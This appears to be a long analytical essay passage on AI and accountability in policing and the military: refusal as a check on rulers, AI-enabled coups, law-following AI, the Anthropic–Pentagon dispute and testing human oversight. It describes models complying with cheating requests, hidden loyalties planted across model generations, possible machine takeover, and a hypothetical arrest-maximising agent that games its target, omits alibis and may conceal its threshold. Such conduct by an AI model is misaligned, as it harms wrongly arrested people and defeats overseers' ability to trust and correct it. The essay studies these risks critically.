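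4. Rulers who use machines therefore need fewer people, and the check that those people provided weakens or disappears.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power". Formal accountability depends on this check. A court can order the arrest of a police chief, but officers have to make the arrest. If the chief commands machines that don't follow court orders, the court can still question and judge him or her, but it can no longer impose consequences.

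One person can expose an illegal operation, but stopping it by refusing orders usually takes more people, because a commander can replace one unwilling officer. Suppose each person who knows about the operation has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that it stays secret is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. If five people know, it is about 90 per cent. In real organisations, people's choices to leak or refuse are not independent, because fear and courage both spread. Copies of one program are even less independent, because if one copy would carry out an order, the others probably would too.

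The third step is currently the weakest. Software can already do much of the watching and sorting that the Stasi's clerks did, and drones can kill, but states still need people to search houses, guard prisoners and hold a city.

### People who refused and people who obeyed

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, which had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen. Some of the militiamen had refused to report for duty. Local officials, without clear instructions from Berlin, decided not to use force, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. In August 1991 officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. The refusals contributed to both outcomes, but so did the size of the crowds, and people in Leipzig knew that Soviet troops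 were unlikely to help the government.

In the same year as the Leipzig march, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and his former troops were among those who fired on civilians. A court martial sent him to prison for five years.

A refusal can also matter when it fails to stop an order. Davidson and colleagues give the example of the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. But the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon accepted a new prosecutor within two weeks.

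There is also much evidence that people obey. In July 1942 the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland, offered to excuse older men who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów. According to the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward. More dropped out once the shooting began, but Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of those assigned to shoot continued until they had killed 1,500 people.

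In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether volunteers would obey instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. In one version of the experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused first, only 4 of 40 did. When another person pressed the switch and the volunteer did a supporting task, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Most people who work with targeting software or candidate lists do similar supporting tasks.

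The chance that soldiers will refuse an order seems to restrain rulers most when troops face a crowd of fellow citizens and can see colleagues hesitate, and least when the victims are foreigners or a despised minority. Replacing soldiers with machines would also remove some abuses, because soldiers sometimes loot, rape and take revenge without orders. A ruler who wanted to prevent such crimes might do so better with machines, but the argument about refusal concerns rulers who order them.

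### Do machines comply more readily?

Researchers have tested part of the third step, the claim that machines carry out improper instructions more often than people do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on cheating for money. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating.

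The first study had 597 participants. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. When they had to write an explicit rule for each number, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. When they trained the program by choosing a set of examples, about half did. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave much the same results. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so some of those counted as dishonest may have wanted only a little cheating.

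For the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 other people and several language models carried them out. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax on earnings that went to the Red Cross:

| Task | Human agents who complied with requests for full cheating | Language models that complied |
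|---|---|---|
| Die rolls and tax | About 25 to 40% across the two tasks | About 95% for die rolls, 60% for tax |

The main difference between the human and machine agents was that the humans more often refused to cheat, even though refusing cost them money. People asked machines for no more cheating than they asked of other people in the die-roll task, and for only slightly more in the tax task.

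The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness were much less effective for three of the four models. This counts against the refusal argument, because a ruler who wants an illegal order carried out will not add an instruction forbidding it.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the use of force. An online participant who refused lost a few cents, whereas a soldier may go to prison, so people probably comply with violent orders more often than these participants complied with requests to cheat. The men at Józefów complied more often. Models may also be more likely to refuse to help with a killing than to misreport a die roll, and the ones in the study date from 2024 or earlier. The result for the dial seems more likely to apply, since it concerns the person giving the order, and a commander can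 demand more strikes or arrests without ever telling anyone to break a rule.

### Seizing power and losing it slowly

Davidson and colleagues take the refusal argument furthest. They argue that if AI surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, a small group could use it to seize control of a state, even an established democracy.

In one scenario, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and in the rush nobody settles what they should do if an order is illegal. In another, the head of an AI company has its systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, and each generation passes it on until it reaches military equipment. A third danger is that a few officials or executives have sole access to the most capable systems and use them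 to hack an army's robots or build weapons in secret.

The plotters would not need to automate a whole army, because small groups succeed when the rest of the army stands aside. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite.

One objection is that the scenarios need technology that does not exist. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the necessary systems were far more capable than those of the time. AI has advanced quickly since then, but no army has robots that could replace its infantry. A second objection is that generals also fear coups and would test for divided loyalties. Competition and crises could plausibly make armies hurry despite this fear, but no one can say how likely every safeguard is to fail together.

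A plotter would also have to trust the machines. If a leader has dismissed the human soldiers and the robots turn out to have aims of their own, nobody is left to restrain them. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could expose everyone to both a coup and a takeover by the machines. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military systems to stage a coup.

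Citizens could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces people in more roles, institutions have less reason to heed them, even if each replacement looks sensible at the time. The paper quotes earlier work that foresaw "a gradual handing-over of control from humans to AI systems" under competitive pressure. On this view, the state's dependence on soldiers who can refuse orders is one case of a wider dependence on people, including workers who can strike and taxpayers who can withhold money.

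*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment or unrest could disrupt the investment on which progress depends. Governments also look after many people whose labour they do not need, such as pensioners. But pensioners can vote, so their example is reassuring only while elections still decide who governs.

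### Accident, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes three ways of looking at AI risks. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, and the usual remedy is better engineering. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a system unethically, and the remedy is to restrict or punish that person. A structural risk arises when technology changes the incentives around it, so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Changing one person's behaviour would then do little good, so the remedy is to change rules and incentives for everyone at once.

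One example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had turned off its emergency braking. They feared that a car that braked too often would look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when the company was reportedly considering cutting the project. The death looked like an accident, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system.

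A ruler who orders machines to fire on a crowd is misusing them, but the reasons the ruler has such machines, and nobody can stop them, are largely structural. Each army has reasons to automate if its rivals do. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it fell behind because they were "operating at machine speed". Punishing a ruler afterwards is a remedy for misuse, but it may come too late if the machines also protect the ruler from punishment.

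The three categories overlap, and most real failures involve some malice, some incompetence and some bad incentives. They are useful mainly as reminders to look for all three. Misalignment belongs mostly with accidents, and it calls for different remedies from unaccountable use:

| | Unaccountable use | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | People give improper or careless orders and do not have to answer for them | The system pursues a goal that its makers or users did not intend |
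| Warning signs | Missing logs, cuts to review staff, unanswered questions from courts and legislatures | Exploiting loopholes in a score, hiding actions, behaving differently under test |
| Remedy | Disclosure, independent inspection, divided command | Better training and testing, monitoring, limits on what the system can reach |
| Effect of perfect obedience | Makes abuse easier | Removes most of the problem |

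The last row shows why progress on one problem can worsen the other. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup is possible even if engineers learn to align AI, because they could align it to one person.

### An agent told to maximise arrests

Some cases belong in both columns. Suppose Chief Marsh gives an AI agent access to face searches, case files and warrant forms, and tells it to maximise arrests for theft. There are 300 unsolved thefts. At the original match threshold, face searches produce a suspect in 60 of them, and half of those suspects are guilty. The agent lowers the threshold until the searches produce a suspect in all 300 cases, but only 45 of the suspects are guilty. Arrests rise from 60 to 300, and wrongful arrests rise from 30 to 255. The agent also finds that judges approve more warrants when the application leaves out the suspect's alibi, so it starts leaving alibis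 out.

If Marsh wanted to catch thieves, the agent is misaligned, because it followed the wording of the instruction rather than its purpose. But if Marsh wanted impressive figures before a budget meeting, it did what its user intended. The arrests and warrant forms would be the same in either case, so an investigator could learn more from how Marsh reacted to the results. A chief who wanted to catch thieves would have stopped the agent rather than asked for more. If the agent concealed the new threshold from Marsh, it was misaligned whatever Marsh wanted.

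*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) describes a similar distinction between crimes that people commit with AI and crimes by AI, in which the system's own autonomy plays a larger part. Leaving out the alibis could be either. Campedelli wants criminologists to stop treating AI only as a tool, which makes sense for agents that find methods nobody suggested. But this shouldn't excuse Marsh, who chose a crude target, gave the agent the means to pursue it and was in a position to check the results.

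Fixing only one problem would not be enough. A better-aligned agent would serve a cynical chief more faithfully, and a vigilant judge could still miss the wrongful arrests if the agent falsified its logs. Marsh's instruction resembles the dial in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues because it lets Marsh benefit from dishonesty without asking for it.

### Building refusal into machines

If fewer people are able to refuse an order, engineers could try to build machines that refuse. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to serve their users only within the law and to refuse unlawful instructions. They fear "AI henchmen", which would serve their users whether or not the orders were legal, and which customers might prefer to buy. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a study of the proposal, explains that the law could place duties directly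 on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. The people who direct the agents would remain liable.

The same study objects that the proposal treats AI too much like ordinary software. Programmers can write a rule into a conventional program, but they can't reduce the behaviour of a deep learning system to fixed rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may not forbid acts that are harmful only when machines do them at great speed or scale. A machine's lack of criminal intent matters less for refusal than for punishment, since a system can decline to fire on a crowd without anyone deciding whether it has a mind.

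The problem is harder when the law permits the abuse. East German law allowed border guards to shoot people who fled. Some guards deliberately missed because of their consciences, but a law-following machine would not have missed on purpose. Even under a decent constitution, someone has to tell the machine what the law is. Davidson and colleagues ask what it should do when two authorities disagree in a constitutional crisis, and note that AI systems often know less about their circumstances than people do and are easier to fool. A leader could give them a false account of events or a clever legal argument that no soldier would take seriously. Law-following machines would still be much better than henchmen, because a ruler would first have to change the law or deceive the machines, which takes time and gives others a chance to notice.

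### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute began between the Pentagon and Anthropic over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its AI. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models to be available for "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's objections on surveillance and autonomous weapons two days before the Minab strike. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. The objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly to present technology. Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove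 critical to national defence, but that today's AI was too unreliable and could not be trusted to show the judgement that professional troops "exhibit every day". This is close to the argument that force should depend on people who can refuse an illegal order, although Amodei did not mention illegal orders.

In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, the first time an American company had received this label. But the Pentagon kept using Claude during a six-month phase-out, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different conclusions.

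In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her order, the Pentagon may stop buying Claude if it dislikes the terms, but it may not punish the company for refusing (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

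In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

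Katsas worries that a system that wrongly judges an order to be illegal could leave soldiers without support in the middle of a battle. This is the best objection to machines that can refuse orders. It has less force against limits that the army and its supplier both know before they sign a contract, since the army can plan around them or buy from someone else.

Critics can also ask why an unelected company should decide how a democracy defends itself. Anthropic has said that operational decisions are for the military and that it objects only to the two uses. But a company can set wider limits in a contract, and voters cannot remove its directors. A supplier's refusal is not a strong check either, because the government can turn to someone else, as it did in 1973, and a rival company may accept the terms. If the appeals ruling stands, refusing will cost more. Anthropic says the designation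 has already cost it billions of dollars in business.

### Armed police robots and drones

Police forces are much further from replacing their officers, but some have tried to arm machines. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building for hours. Police drove a bomb-disposal robot up to him and detonated an explosive, the first time American police are known to have killed someone with a robot. People made every decision, and a grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

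The robot changed the choice the Dallas police faced. Police may usually kill only to stop a serious threat, and officers under fire have little time to consider alternatives. A robot can approach without risking an officer's life, so police could use it to wait longer or to deliver tear gas. It also makes killing safer for those who order it. The Dallas gunman was still threatening people, so the police's decision to kill him may be easier to defend than most future cases.

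San Francisco's governing board voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, with the approval of a high-ranking officer. Supporters wanted police to have this option in mass shootings where any other approach would get people killed. The board reversed the decision a week later, after protests. The policy would still have required a person to decide whether to kill, but only a few senior officers could have made that decision.

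Weapons meant not to kill raise a different problem, because police are likely to use them more often. North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, but the law does not ban Tasers or tear gas. In June 2022 Axon, the company that makes Tasers, announced plans for a drone that could fire one at a school shooter. Most of its ethics board had already voted against even a limited police trial. The board had no power to veto a product, so members who objected had little recourse except to resign and explain why. Nine of the twelve resigned, and Axon paused the project.

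## Testing whether human oversight is real

Keeping people in charge of arrests and strikes preserves the chance that someone will refuse a bad order, but only if they can tell it is bad. Governments often promise meaningful human control or human oversight without explaining how anyone could check for it. Philosophers have proposed conditions for such control that an investigator could apply to a particular decision. Auditors and inspectors of these systems mostly examine the software or the paperwork, and seldom measure how well human reviewers catch mistakes.

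### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that a person can be in the loop and still have too little information or too few options to control anything. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means the system responds to the facts and human reasons that matter in the situation. If a commander wants to spare children, the system must report children when, and only when, they are at the target. A run of correct answers does not prove that the system can do this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave good results but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

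Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person does not have to be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Tracing fails if no single person has both kinds of understanding. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but think that only commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

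The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit fails both conditions. The search and the line-up both tested only resemblance, so an innocent lookalike would have been almost as likely to be picked out as the real thief. Asking Williams where he had been would have made the process respond to the fact that mattered. The examiner knew that a match was only a lead but left the arrest to the detective. The detective was responsible for the arrest but treated the match as stronger evidence than it was. The detective may well deserve blame, but neither the detective nor the examiner had both kinds of understanding.

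At Minab, the target record would have been the same whether the building held soldiers or schoolchildren, so the process did not track the most important fact. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone met the tracing condition, because the Pentagon has not disclosed what the approving officer or the commanders knew about the age of their records. If CNN's sources are right that senior commanders ignored warnings about the target lists, those commanders may have come closest to meeting that condition, which would make them more responsible.

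The two conditions do not require a person to approve each attack. In the earlier example of the lorry, Major Hale knew the autonomous weapon's error rate and could have had more control than Lieutenant Brandt, who approved a strike based only on a label. The conditions also do not guarantee good behaviour, because a commander can meet both while knowingly using an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack.

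### Green's burden of proof

Many lawmakers have required human oversight without defining it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input but do not define the term.

Green argues that most research shows people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, thought live facial recognition matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrule risk scores, but often to detain people the software had recommended for release.

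Requiring human oversight that does not work can do harm, because it makes a poor system look safe and shifts blame to the people who use it. After Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition had not failed. The companies behind the system also blamed its operators. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible, since they had chosen to put the technology into use. Operators who take the blame for a system's failures in this way act as a "moral crumple zone", and a legal requirement for human review can help put them in that position.

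Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it should have to show in writing that the tool is suitable and that staff can catch its errors. The evidence would come from experiments, first with volunteers and then with the staff who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. Until an agency has such evidence, Green says, everyone should assume that its human oversight does not work.

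Others are more hopeful. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed and looks for conditions under which oversight works, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework for making it effective. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues agree with Green that overseers without training or authority can be worse than none, because they make decisions seem more legitimate than they are. But they think good regulation can make oversight more than a formality.

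Green accepts that better design might help, for instance by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. But even perfect human review could not justify a tool that is unjust even when it works, and Green considers police facial recognition to be such a tool.

One difficulty with Green's proposal is that it sets a higher standard for new tools than for existing methods. Detectives do not need experimental evidence to keep using line-ups, even though mistaken witnesses have contributed to many wrongful convictions. A fair test would compare the algorithm and its reviewers with what the agency does now. It would also be hard to get public approval for a secret targeting system, so legislators with security clearance would have to approve it instead.

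### A safeguard tested in Britain

Retrospective face searches in Britain offer a test of Green's argument. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, police compare images with more than 16.5 million facial records in the Police National Database. An operator verifies a match before passing it to an investigating officer.

The National Physical Laboratory found that the database's software wrongly matched Black and Asian people far more often than white people, and the finding became public in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

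An official summary of the test, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, said police were confident their "established training, processes and operational practices" protected the public from the bias. Green distrusts this kind of reassurance. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said there was no evidence the bias had harmed anyone in an individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

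The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, gives the main findings. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, or that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Some did too little to corroborate possible matches, and in a small number of cases relying too heavily on the results led police to act inappropriately. Users had also submitted images that were blurred or showed several faces.

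So officials had relied on a safeguard before inspectors had tested it, and some of the people who were supposed to provide it did not know the basic rule. This supports Green. The inspection also partly supports those who want to improve oversight, because police can teach investigators what a match means and program the software to reject blurred images. Testing whether such changes worked would require knowing how often reviewers accept a wrong match, and a finding that over-reliance occurred in a small number of cases does not provide that rate.

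Five ICO audits of police facial recognition led to 107 recommendations. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO found compliance "inconsistent overall" and called for clearer senior oversight, better training and better records. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that compliance was better for live than for retrospective recognition. Essex Police had nonetheless paused its live deployments before its audit because of possible inaccuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

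These audits mainly test whether police follow data protection law, so a force could do well in one and still arrest the wrong person. Outsiders may also learn little from them. Computer Weekly reported that the public summary of the ICO's 2025 audit of South Wales and Gwent Police contained almost no specifics.

### What tests and assessments leave out

The best-known accuracy tests of face recognition come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on large collections of photographs and counts false matches and misses. This is a good way to compare products under the same conditions. It does not test how they perform with the blurred stills an officer may upload and the threshold a police force chooses, or how well a person reviews the results.

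Figures from real deployments better reflect actual use, but the police usually produce them. The Metropolitan Police said that a pilot in Croydon scanned almost half a million faces with "just one false alert". Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that the force has not released the full evaluation, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

Bias audits break down errors by race, sex or age. They can reveal unfair software, but fair software can also have unequal effects if police use it mostly on one group. Suppose a search leads to a wrong match 1 per cent of the time for everyone. An audit of the software alone would find no disparity, but if police run 900 searches for Black suspects and 100 for white suspects, the first group of searches will produce about nine wrong matches and the second about one.

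In an impact assessment, an agency considers a project's risks in advance. A data protection impact assessment covers what personal information the agency will use and whether that use is lawful. In the Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* for retrospective searches, the section on data protection and privacy law takes up about 13 of just over 30 pages. The fundamental-rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act is broader and includes risks such as discrimination. Both kinds of assessment can stop a bad project or improve it, but they record what an agency expects, so someone still has to check whether the predicted safeguards worked.

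Public registers show which systems exist. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites a US federal inventory of 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of which agencies classed as high-impact. But a register counts systems rather than decisions, so an app like Mobile Fortify could be a single entry however often agents use it. Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools to a set standard. This would give agencies a reason to test their systems, but courts could defer to an agency whose audit never tested its human reviewers.

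### Checking the Pentagon

Before an army adopts a new weapon, military lawyers can review whether soldiers could use it lawfully. Such a review can exclude a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. It is less useful for judging how a unit will use the weapon under pressure, and software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported on whether the Pentagon follows its own guidelines for responsible AI. According to officials, AI weapons and other projects did not always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO surveyed included weapons that recognise targets. The Pentagon chose an office in 2022 to oversee responsible use, but by February 2026 only three of the office's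 ten authorised posts had been filled (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

Officials who want to follow the guidelines may struggle to find them. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI project through the Pentagon's process for buying software. The requirements for human oversight were scattered across supplementary documents, so each project office had to work out for itself how to apply them. More staff and clearer instructions would help. But even a project that follows every guideline may give operators too little time to judge a target, and an audit of projects in development cannot show how the systems will perform in a war.

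Civilian-harm tracking records the harm that operations cause. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The count left out everyone killed in airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Such totals also don't show which deaths involved AI, or whether a reviewer could have prevented them.

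The count also depends on the people who investigate. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. If fewer investigators confirm fewer deaths, the official total could fall even as the real one rises. An assistant might help a small team get through a backlog, but someone needs to check it for mistakes.

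### What an override rate can show

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is the simplest direct measure of oversight. It is useful only alongside an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 per cent of them wrong, and reviewers reject 2 per cent. Even if all 20 rejected recommendations were wrong, 80 of the 100 errors would still pass. That is 8 per cent of all recommendations:

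minimum share of errors that pass = error rate − override rate

On the disputed figures for Lavender, rejecting 2 per cent of the 37,000 names would have let at least 2,960 wrong ones pass.

The true number could be higher, because reviewers may reject correct recommendations as well. This table shows what could happen to 1,000 recommendations:

| | Wrong recommendations | Rejected | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
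|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rejection is right | 100 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Reviewers reject at random | 100 | 20 | 2 | 98 |
| Better software, every rejection is right | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Reviewers reject many at random | 100 | 300 | 30 | 70 |

The first three rows have the same low override rate, but the number of errors that get past reviewers ranges from none to 98. A low rate alone therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are careless or the software is good. A high rate can also mislead, as in the last row, where reviewers look independent but reject 270 correct recommendations.

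Reviewers can disagree with an algorithm more often to satisfy an auditor without checking anything. This is a problem for official guidance, described by Green, that treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

Time per decision has a similar weakness. A very short time is strong evidence against a proper check, because nobody can read a long file in 20 seconds. But a longer time doesn't prove that the officer checked the file, which may stay open for ten minutes while they deal with something else.

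A better measure compares the software's errors with the errors that people act on. The British government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists incorrect alerts and incorrect interventions separately. If there were ten incorrect alerts and officers intervened after only two, they would have stopped eight mistakes. In a three-day deployment at the port of Holyhead, however, the cameras scanned 2,038 faces and produced no alerts, so the deployment did not test the officers' judgement.

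### Planted errors and second looks

To test its reviewers without waiting for real mistakes, an agency can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screeners notice.

Suppose an agency plants 50 wrong recommendations and reviewers catch ten, or 20 per cent. If they catch real errors at the same rate, they will miss about 80 of the 100 errors in the first example. With only 50 planted errors, though, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11 and 33 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If an army's planted errors involve only obvious hospitals, it will not learn whether its reviewers can spot a school on an old military site. Reviewers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so the tests need to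 be frequent and unannounced.

Agencies can also audit approvals by giving a random sample of them to a second reviewer, who sees the evidence but not the software's recommendation or the first decision. If 8 per cent of approvals are wrong, a sample of 50 has more than a 98 per cent chance of including at least one error. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 5 per cent, so finding no errors in the sample would be weak evidence that there are no rare mistakes. A second reviewer is also unlikely to catch errors that come from an outdated source, such as the Minab record, if they rely on the same source.

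### Can one method serve all three technologies?

Testing reviewers with planted errors works best for face searches. A supervisor can submit a photograph of someone who is not in the database, see whether the analyst still chooses a candidate, and stop the test before anyone opens an investigation.

An army can add a false target to its targeting software during an exercise, but putting one on a live list would be reckless unless something reliably prevented an attack. Exercises also cannot fully reproduce the pressure of war. Armies therefore need to audit real approvals as well, using later images, witnesses and records of who died. The army often controls much of this evidence, whereas someone police have wrongly arrested may be able to prove an alibi.

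Human oversight of crime forecasts is even harder to test, because a trainer cannot easily plant a forecast that is clearly wrong. Trainers could show officers the same video of a street with and without a "high-risk" label and ask whether they would stop anyone. If officers chose to make more stops when they saw the label, they would be treating a forecast about a place as evidence about a person. This test would not show whether the forecasts were accurate, so a police force would also have to compare them with an analyst's.

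General-purpose language models also complicate the choice. Relins and Birks argue that police forces can learn from another force's evaluation of a narrow tool if they use it for the same task, but that findings about a general-purpose model transfer poorly from one task to another. A reviewer who catches a planted false date in a summary may still miss an omitted alibi. So no single test can cover all these systems, but agencies could keep the same basic record for each: what the software recommended, what the reviewer saw and decided, how long the review took, and what investigators later found.

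### From proven harm to consequences

None of these tools measures how often a proven harm leads to consequences, although the possibility of consequences is part of Bovens's definition of accountability. A public record could list every case in which an inquiry or court established that an agency had wrongly arrested, injured or killed someone. It would state whether anyone paid compensation, changed a rule or faced discipline, and how long this took. For the Kabul case, it would show an admission of error, a promise of compensation and no punishment.

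Such a record would also have to include allegations that the agency rejected or never investigated. Suppose there are 100 credible allegations. Investigators confirm 40 of them, and ten of those lead to consequences, so the rate of consequences among confirmed allegations is 25 per cent. If the agency cuts its investigators and they confirm only the ten clearest cases, all of which lead to consequences, the rate rises to 100 per cent, although no more victims have received anything than before.

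The record would also need to show who faced consequences. A police force could discipline a detective after every wrongful arrest and still never hold accountable the officials who chose the software, the threshold and the training.

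## Rules for police and border forces

The law partly determines whether the officials who choose software and thresholds have to answer for their choices. Police may have to justify a search to a judge beforehand, answer to a regulator afterwards, or answer only to their own superiors. The consequences range from none to a court order.

### The European Union's bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. Article 5 bans a few uses and has applied since February 2025. One ban covers software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

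The word "solely" weakens this ban. A force could have an analyst glance at each name on a list of likely offenders, then argue that the assessment was partly human. The ban also generally does not cover forecasts about places, and it would not have covered the first version of Chicago's list, because it predicted who would be a victim.

Article 5 also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if the application fails they must stop and delete the data. Police can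 rely on the exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it.

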